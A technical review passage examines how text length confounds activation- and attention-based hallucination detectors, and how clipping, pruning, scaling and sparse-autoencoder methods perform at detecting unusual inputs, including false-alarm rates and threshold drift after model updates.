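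Yeats and colleagues conclude that different statistics capture different types of hallucination, but token count alone could produce the same pattern, because incoherent responses were longer and incomplete ones shorter. In the earlier example, the first token has length 1,000, the other tokens have length 10, and all are at right angles to one another. With $m$ tokens, the hidden score is $\log100+\log(10{,}000)/m$, and the two scores change with $m$ as follows.

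| Tokens | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.07 | 0.019 |
| 40 | 4.84 | 0.040 |
| 120 | 4.68 | 0.120 |

Longer texts have lower hidden scores and higher matrix entropy, which matches all four results. The hidden score falls because dividing by $m$ dilutes the first token's large contribution. Without the massive first token, the hidden score would be 4.61 at every length, but matrix entropy would still rise with length, from 3.00 to 4.79.

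Repetition lowers the hidden score even without a massive activation. The determinant of $G$ is a product with one factor per token, the squared length of the component of that token's vector orthogonal to the earlier tokens' vectors. If a token has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with an earlier one, this component has at most 19 percent of the vector's squared length, which pulls the average down. Matrix entropy still tends to rise, because each near-copy adds a little variety.

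Differences between the subjects also fit the length explanation. For incomplete responses, matrix entropy had an AUROC of 0.00 on multiplication, 0.33 on dates and 0.50 on word counts. Word-count questions are probably the longest because they contain the whole list of words to search, so cutting the answer short would change the total length of question and answer by the smallest proportion.

Length can't explain all the changes in these scores. Inserting "probably" before the answer adds a token, which should lower the hidden score slightly, but on multiplication the hidden score separated such responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.99. The factual errors in multiplication hardly changed the length either. Length could, however, explain the results for repetition and truncation without either score detecting incoherence or incompleteness. A good test would be to repeat a correct answer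 without changing its number. If matrix entropy rises just as much, it is responding to the repetition.

### Longer prompts or harder questions

Two of the four kinds of difficulty that Jin and colleagues studied, extra answer options and long contexts, also make the prompt longer. When they expanded multiple-choice questions from 10 options to 15 and then 20, each new option added text, although they describe the change as isolating difficulty from textual variation because the question itself stays the same.

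Token count can't limit measures of the last hidden state as it limits matrix entropy, because that state has the same number of coordinates for every prompt. It could still affect them through attention. When a head averages over more tokens, more of the differences between those tokens cancel out, so the last token might receive a vector closer to the pattern that all prompts share. If a few large coordinates dominate that pattern, longer prompts will look more concentrated, even if they are easy. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would produce the same trend as difficulty.

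Knowledge conflicts are the best evidence that length is not the whole explanation. Concentration rose when a false context replaced a truthful one, a change that need not affect length much. The stray-word prompts also support this, since replacing a related sentence with a single word presumably shortened the prompt.

When a prompt has extra options or a long context, the change in concentration could come from the added length or the added difficulty. A researcher could separate the two by adding ten options that are as long as the plausible ones but obviously wrong. If concentration rises as much as it does with plausible options, the extra text is responsible. For mathematics problems, it would help to calculate the correlation between concentration and difficulty among problems of similar length.

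Brzezinka's results on famous names are harder to explain by token count. Famous athletes' names are slightly shorter than invented ones, averaging 3.19 tokens against 3.90 in the two smaller Bielik models and 6.17 against 6.76 in the larger ones. Token count distinguishes the two groups with AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.612, far below those of concentration.

Other comparisons rule out length more firmly. Token count separated famous writers and musicians from invented ones no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.509, while concentration still separated them well. In the two larger models, concentration also separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly, while token count had an AUROC of 0.518. Length may play a small part in separating obscure athletes from invented ones, since token count reached 0.638 in the larger models, the same models in which concentration did best.

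### Answer length as a detector

Length is a bigger problem when a detector uses the answer as well as the question, because wrong answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared published detectors with the number of tokens in the answer, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B's answers to questions from three benchmarks. One detector was effective rank, calculated as the exponential of matrix entropy, so it can't exceed the token count. The table gives averages over the benchmarks when another language model graded the answers, with Llama first and Mistral second.

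| Score | Correlation with answer length | AUROC, no examples in the prompt | AUROC, five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.638 / 0.611 | 0.678 / 0.697 |
| LLM-Check's hidden score | −0.19 / 0.31 | 0.520 / 0.544 | 0.648 / 0.641 |
| Answer length | | 0.643 / 0.644 | 0.671 / 0.693 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.760 / 0.712 | 0.773 / 0.732 |

Effective rank performs almost identically to answer length, which can be measured without access to the model's activations. Janiak and colleagues expected hallucinations to accompany low effective rank, reasoning that the model was using less of its context. But longer answers have higher effective ranks and are more often wrong, so hallucinations probably accompany high effective rank instead. The hidden score is much less related to length, as expected from dividing by the token count, but it performs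 close to chance when the prompt contains no examples. Semantic entropy outperforms length in every column, though it requires sampling several answers.

These AUROCs would have been higher if the answers had been graded with ROUGE, as in many studies. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "1813", the reply "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores lower because of its extra words. With ROUGE grading, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.765 for both models, and answer length had an AUROC of 0.790 for Llama and 0.908 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts. After four repetitions, the AUROC on one benchmark rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

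In an extreme case, a grader might mark every answer over 20 tokens wrong while a detector reported only the token count. The detector's AUROC would be 1.00 even if every answer were true. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) proved that when a detector and a grader share such a bias, it systematically distorts the ranking of detectors, and more data would not average it out. They confirmed this for length with seven grading methods, eight detectors, four models and four datasets. Language models used as graders were the least biased by length, which supports Janiak and colleagues' choice of grader.

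### Attention entropy and attention Gini

Longer wrong answers also complicate the evidence on attention. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) scores an answer by the attention entropy at its last token, averaged over heads, on the theory that diffuse attention means unclear evidence. But the maximum possible entropy rises with every token in the question and answer, so a longer answer can score higher because of its length.

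Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, were aware of the problem. They note that features based on individual attention weights depend on the length of the text, and replace some of them with percentiles. This gives every text the same number of features, but it doesn't remove length from the entropy they also use. They divide all the weights in a head's attention matrix by their total and take the entropy of the result. Each of the $T$ rows sums to 1, so if the calculation includes every weight, this joint entropy is exactly

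$$\log T+\text{the average attention entropy of the rows}.$$

Doubling the length of a text adds 0.69 through the first term, whatever the model attends to.

Jalilifard and colleagues found higher attention entropy for hallucinated answers in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but almost no difference in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, where most heads gave more weight to the current token itself during hallucinations. Length could explain part of the Llama and Mistral result, because Janiak and colleagues found length to be a usable sign of errors in versions of the same two models, on one of the same benchmarks. Comparing right and wrong answers with equal token counts would show how much of the result comes from length. Whatever the cause, high attention entropy isn't a general sign of a wrong answer, because two of the four models showed almost no difference.

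*MAGIC* (Acharya, Oli and colleagues, 2026) used the Gini index to measure how unevenly medical models attend to an image and to the question about it. For each head, it pooled the weights from all answer tokens to all question tokens and computed their Gini index, then did the same for the weights to image tokens. A logistic regression on these values predicted hallucinations with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.89 across two models and three datasets, similar to or slightly better than four other attention-based detectors. In the most informative heads, hallucinated answers usually came with more concentrated attention to the question and more diffuse attention to the image.

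The Gini index of this list of attention weights depends on the number of question tokens and the number of answer tokens. If a head attends equally to four question tokens and ignores the rest, the index is $1-4/n$ for a question of $n$ tokens, which is 0.80 for 20 tokens and 0.90 for 40. That increase of 0.10 is about twice the largest difference between hallucinated and other answers among the text heads that Acharya and colleagues list, which was 0.049. Adding answer tokens can also change the index, because later tokens can also attend to the answer so far and may give less weight to the question. If one answer token spreads 90 percent of its attention evenly over the question and a later one spreads 30 percent evenly, the index is 0 for each token separately but 0.25 for both together.

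Longer answers should therefore raise the index for both the question and the image. Hallucinated answers mostly had a lower index for the image, so length can't explain the whole pattern, though it might explain some of the difference in attention to the question. Acharya and colleagues compare their method only with other attention-based detectors. A classifier given only the numbers of question and answer tokens would be a useful comparison. Computing the index separately for each answer token and averaging the results would remove the effect of unequal totals.

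One study's weakest results, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72, came from the whole attention matrix. Half of that matrix is zeros because tokens can't attend to later ones. If the calculation includes those zeros, the Gini index of perfectly even attention approaches 2/3 as the text grows, which leaves little room for real differences.

### Wording that reveals the label

Matching answers for length would still leave differences in format and wording. Dubanowska and colleagues showed that guessing from the type of task works nearly as well as a leading detector on RAGTruth. To check whether activations reveal that type, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's vector at the last token to recognize prompts containing JSON data, and it was right every time. Jin and colleagues measured concentration in the same kind of vector, so a difference in concentration between two benchmarks, or two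 parts of one, may reflect a difference in format.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on the dataset and with linear probes. They also found that the performance of a detector that isn't trained on labelled data can depend heavily on its settings. On the Dolly benchmark, ReDeEP scored 0.622 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

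Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for wording cues in six benchmarks. In four of them, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A baseline that measures only the overlap in wording between an answer and the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Because the baseline uses the reference answer, its scores don't prove that a detector without it could do as well. But a prompt that contains both answers also gives the model the correct one, so the model's activations could reflect the same comparison.

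In a more direct test, the model wrote its own answers. On HaluEval, the AUROC of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

Their reported results on the other two benchmarks, where models wrote the answers freely, are inconsistent. They write that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78. One figure puts the wording baseline at about 0.50 for these benchmarks, but the table gives 0.77 on HaluBench, and they use the higher number to calculate DRIFT's lead of 0.144. If 0.77 is correct, HaluBench also contains strong wording cues, and DRIFT's 0.915 there is less impressive than it looks. INSIDE, which scores the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix over several sampled answers, is therefore the detector in the comparison most similar to the hidden score. It scored 0.50 on both benchmarks.

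## Detecting unusual inputs

An anomaly detector checks whether an input is unlike the normal traffic, not whether the model answers it correctly. For example, a bank that runs a chatbot for questions about accounts may want to know when somebody asks for a bread recipe, even if the chatbot gets the recipe right. The chatbot might also make mistakes on ordinary account questions, but the detector isn't meant to catch those.

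A model's uncertainty is a poor measure of whether an input is unusual. An image classifier is uncertain about a dog that could belong to either of two breeds, even if its training set is full of such dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on uncertainty mistakenly flag inputs as unusual when they are only ambiguous, and that detectors based on distances between activation vectors make a similar mistake with inputs that are only far away. Larger models and more data don't fix either problem. Concentration is also an indirect sign, so its value has to be shown on inputs that really are unusual.

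### Clipping, pruning and scaling

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Three well-known methods change the activations in the penultimate layer before the network computes a score for each class. They then calculate the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. It is high when at least one class score is high, and the methods treat images with a low energy score as unusual.

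*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) studied a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's units had similar average activations on ImageNet images, but some had much higher averages than the rest on images from other collections. ReAct therefore clips every activation at a fixed limit, the 90th percentile for ImageNet images. With a cut-off that accepts 95 percent of ImageNet images, clipping reduced the share of unusual images that were also accepted (the miss rate) from 58 to 31 percent. The miss rate was 45 percent with clipping at the 99th percentile and 75 percent with clipping at the 65th, which was worse than no clipping.

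These averages don't show that a single unusual image produces concentrated activity. Each ImageNet class might strongly activate its own few units, and the average over 1,000 classes would still be flat. One of the other collections consists of plants, so its average could be uneven because its images are less varied.

ASH, short for activation shaping, works on the small activations instead. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) set up to 90 percent of each image's activations to zero and enlarged the rest, which raised the average AUROC on ImageNet from 0.862 to 0.951. Another version gives all the remaining units the same value and leaves the total activation unchanged. Its best setting keeps 35 percent of the units, so activation is equally concentrated for every image, yet the AUROC was again 0.951. That version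 must therefore distinguish images by which units remain and by the total activation.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, kept the enlargement and dropped the pruning. Their method, SCALE, multiplies every activation $a_j$ by $e^r$, where

$$r=\frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top 15\%}} a_j}.$$

The reciprocal, $1/r$, is the share of total activation in the top 15 percent of units. It resembles Top-k energy but uses the activations instead of their squares. Xu and colleagues found that this share is larger for unusual images, so SCALE enlarges their activations less.

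They explain the difference with a simple model in which activations are Gaussian before the network sets the negative ones to zero, and familiar images have a higher mean relative to the standard deviation. For a familiar image with a mean of half a standard deviation, the top 15 percent of units hold 44 percent of the activation and $e^r$ is 9.6. For an unfamiliar image with a mean of zero, the top 15 percent hold 58 percent and $e^r$ is 5.5, so the familiar image is boosted almost twice as much.

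In the same model, pruning the lower 85 percent removes 56 percent of the familiar image's activation but only 42 percent of the unusual image's, which should bring their scores closer together. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that pruning alone lowered the AUROC. But Djurisic and colleagues, using a different set of unusual images, found that pruning raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.890, so the model alone can't explain the effect of pruning.

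### Why the methods fail on some transformers

The table gives AUROCs for two networks trained on ImageNet and tested on the same five collections of unusual images. "Near" collections resemble the ImageNet classes and "far" ones do not. The ResNet-50 figures come from Xu and colleagues. The figures for the vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as tokens, come from *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026).

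| Method | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Vision transformer, near | Vision transformer, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.624 | 0.790 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 | 0.693 | 0.857 |
| ASH | 0.796 | 0.965 | 0.532 | 0.516 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.965 | | |

The SCALE figures combine $r$ with the energy score, so they overstate how well the top share would perform alone. ASH's performance drops almost to chance on the transformer. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that both ASH and SCALE fail on networks whose penultimate activations can be negative, and *CORE* (2026) similarly attributes ASH's failure to its assumption that activations are sparse.

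The ratio $r$ is unreliable when positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the transformer's final vector has 768 coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top 15 percent add up to about 179, but the full sum typically lies within 28 of zero. The ratio is then a small random number that has little to do with concentration. Top-k energy avoids this problem because squares can't cancel, though it still depends on the choice of axes.

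Comparisons of newer methods have not settled which approach is best. *AdaSCALE* (2025) chooses the percentile separately for each image. According to *DAVIS* (2026), it relies on the observation that slight changes to the pixels shift the top activations more in unusual images. DAVIS had a miss rate of 16 percent against AdaSCALE's 39 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, but AdaSCALE was 4.5 points better on ImageNet with ResNet-50. *Catalyst* (2026) also beat AdaSCALE on CIFAR-100, another small-image benchmark, with a miss rate of 39 percent against 58.

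Even the older gains depend on the setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) added ReAct and ASH to nine scoring rules on two smaller types of network. ReAct increased the average error of all nine, and ASH made little difference to most.

### Missing familiar features

In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which says that classifiers detect a new kind of object mainly because familiar features are missing. A network trained on cats and trucks has no unit for antlers. Given a new kind of object, its units for familiar features such as fur and wheels respond more weakly than usual, which lowers its highest class score.

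Researchers trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes activated about 10 units above a fixed level, compared with about 6 for images from the other four classes. In a second experiment, they blurred the objects in photographs to find out which units responded to them. They then examined the new image with the lowest top score. Its score was 7.5 points below the class average, and 6.2 of those points were explained by weak activity in units that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class.

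The hypothesis predicts less total activity for unusual inputs, but not whether that activity will be more or less concentrated. Suppose a familiar image raises 10 of 100 units to a value of 3, and an unusual image raises only 6 to that value. If all the other units are silent, Treves–Rolls sparseness falls from 0.10 to 0.06, which indicates more concentrated activity for the unusual image. If the other units all have a value of 1, it rises from 0.80 to 0.85, which indicates more even activity. The same loss of familiar features can therefore raise or lower the measure, depending on the background activity.

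A detector that relies on familiar features fails in predictable ways. Hiding a known object removes those features. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. A photograph of a dog beside an unknown animal will probably pass as normal, because the dog supplies all the expected features. New categories that closely resemble known ones cause confident mistakes, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

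Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the highest class score would perform better than Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector lies from the average for each class, allowing for how the units vary together. It did in all five of their comparisons, but not on the vision transformer, a newer network. There, the supplement to *Sparsity as a Key* gives 0.872 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.775 for the highest class score. The hypothesis also doesn't explain ReAct's main observation, since a lack of familiar features wouldn't make some units unusually active.

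### Equal concentration, different units

Suppose the bank's chatbot had six units that each responded to one topic.

| Question | Loan | Account | Interest | Oven | Flour | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I repay my loan early?" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "How long should I bake bread?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Both rows contain the same numbers, so every concentration measure gives them the same value. Treves–Rolls sparseness, for example, is 0.36 for each. But the questions share no active unit, so their cosine similarity is 0. A detector that compared new questions with the average loan question would flag the bread question.

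A network's units often respond to several concepts, so several recent detectors use the more interpretable features of sparse autoencoders instead. Oh and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features, of which 128 can be active for any image, on the vector that a vision transformer uses for classification. They built a profile of each class by averaging the features over its training images. They then measured how much a new image differs from the profile of its predicted class in how it divides activity among that class's main features. This measure had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.814 for cosine similarity on the same features.

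They describe the profile of normal images as sharp and that of unusual images as flatter. Their plots average many images and order the features to suit the normal ones, so unusual images that each activate a different few features would look flat even if each was highly concentrated. The result shows that unusual images don't match the class profile, but it is weak evidence of how concentrated single images are, so it doesn't necessarily contradict SCALE.

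*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) trained a separate autoencoder for each of several layers and averaged the cosine similarities to the predicted class. Across eight datasets with unfamiliar content, the AUROC averaged 0.924 on a vision transformer and 0.896 on ResNet-50. Textures and corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while a dataset of new object classes was easiest to detect in the last layer.

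On the five datasets that both studies used, this method averages 0.889 with the vision transformer, compared with 0.875 for a refined Mahalanobis distance on ordinary activations. The autoencoder therefore adds a little, but a method that only tracks which units are active already achieves most of the performance.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, apply the idea to off-topic text in two Gemma 2 models. At each layer, they average a text's features over its tokens, discard features that are common in all text, and mark the ten strongest remaining ones as active. Every text then has ten equally active features per layer, so concentration can't help identify off-topic text. They count how often each feature follows another from one layer to the next in normal texts, and give a high anomaly score to texts with many rare transitions.

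With one news topic treated as normal and three others as unusual, the AUROC averaged 0.919 for the 2-billion-parameter model. Another way of scoring the transitions gave 0.912 with the same features, but only 0.753 with the 32 strongest coordinates of the raw activations instead. Many of those 32 may have been coordinates that are large for every text.

Some of the detector's errors are reasonable, such as accepting a technology story headed "Gateway Reports Smaller Quarterly Loss" when business news was the normal class. It did much worse when normal traffic covered 150 narrow kinds of request, from banking to mechanical instructions, with AUROCs of 0.739 for the smaller model and 0.836 for the larger. Many of these requests activate the same features, so their transitions don't clearly show what is normal.

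None of the three studies tested activation entropy or Top-k energy on the same inputs, so the size of the advantage over concentration measures is unknown. Concentration responds to some abnormal text, such as Jin and colleagues' prompts with stray words, but a recipe in ordinary prose might not change it.

### Most alarms are false when anomalies are rare

Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, and a detector catches 80 percent of the anomalies and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of normal inputs. It flags 80 of the 100 anomalies and 990 of the 9,900 normal inputs. Only 80 of its 1,070 alarms, about 7.5 percent, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of anomalies, $t$ the share of them caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the proportion of correct alarms is

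$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A detector like this would have an AUROC of about 0.93 if its readings for both groups were Gaussian with equal spread. AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so a detector can score this high even when most of its alarms are false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent, with no loss of detections, for half the alarms to be right.

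When SCALE wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary images on ResNet-50, it caught 83 percent of the far images and 40 percent of the near ones. If 1 percent of all images were unusual, about 14 percent of its alarms would be correct if those images were far, and about 7.5 percent if they were near.

Shaheen and Mendelson's results show the same effect. When newsgroup posts served as normal traffic, the smaller Gemma model had a higher AUROC on one unusual dataset (0.985) than on another (0.970). But the average proportion of correct alarms over all thresholds was 0.64 for the first and 0.97 for the second, probably because the first dataset supplied far fewer unusual texts.

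Whether 7.5 percent is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. An alarm that blocks a customer would be wrong more than twelve times for each time it was right. Alarms could still be worthwhile if they send inputs to a slower, more accurate check, because that check would run on only 11 percent of the traffic, which would include 80 percent of the anomalies. Only about 1 in 450 of the inputs that raised no alarm would be anomalous.

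### One-sided and two-sided thresholds

A one-sided threshold flags only readings above a limit, or only those below one, so it suits cases where the direction of the change is known. A two-sided threshold flags both extremes, which is useful because anomalies can move concentration either way, as in the example with silent and active background units. The table compares the two types for Gaussian readings, with each set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

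| Anomalous readings | Caught by one-sided threshold (above +1.64 standard deviations) | Caught by two-sided threshold (beyond ±1.96) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred 2 standard deviations above normal | 64% | 52% |
| Centred 2 standard deviations below normal | 0.01% | 52% |

The two-sided threshold scores 12 points lower than a one-sided threshold set in the right direction, but it avoids the almost complete failure of one set in the wrong direction. If half the anomalies were high and half low, the AUROC of the raw reading would be 0.5, and a researcher might discard a measure that could catch half of them. Scoring each input by its distance from the mean for normal inputs, in either direction, would reveal the signal.

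### After a model update

All these thresholds work as intended only if the readings for normal inputs don't shift. If further training raises the average normal reading by half a standard deviation, false alarms rise from 5 to 13 percent with the one-sided threshold and to 8 percent with the two-sided one. A downward shift of the same size is harder to notice because the one-sided threshold gives fewer false alarms, which looks like an improvement. But if the readings for anomalies fall as well, that threshold catches only 44 percent of the high anomalies instead of 64.

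ReAct's clipping limit has the same weakness because it comes from one network's activations. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* re-estimates it for every trained model. ASH ranks the activations within each image, so its pruning needs no stored limit, but the cut-off for the final score still needs checking.

Detectors that depend on which units are active must be rebuilt when a newly trained model replaces the old one. Unit 200 in the new model need not respond to the same inputs as unit 200 in the old one, so the stored class profiles and autoencoders become useless. A concentration measure can still be computed in the same way, but its normal range may have shifted, so the threshold may need resetting.

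Shaheen and Mendelson recommend setting thresholds on representative normal traffic and watching the errors over time. Running a fixed set of normal inputs through the model after every update also helps. If the readings for this set change, the model has changed and the threshold needs resetting. If they stay the same while alarms become more frequent, the traffic has changed, and somebody should look at what people are now asking.
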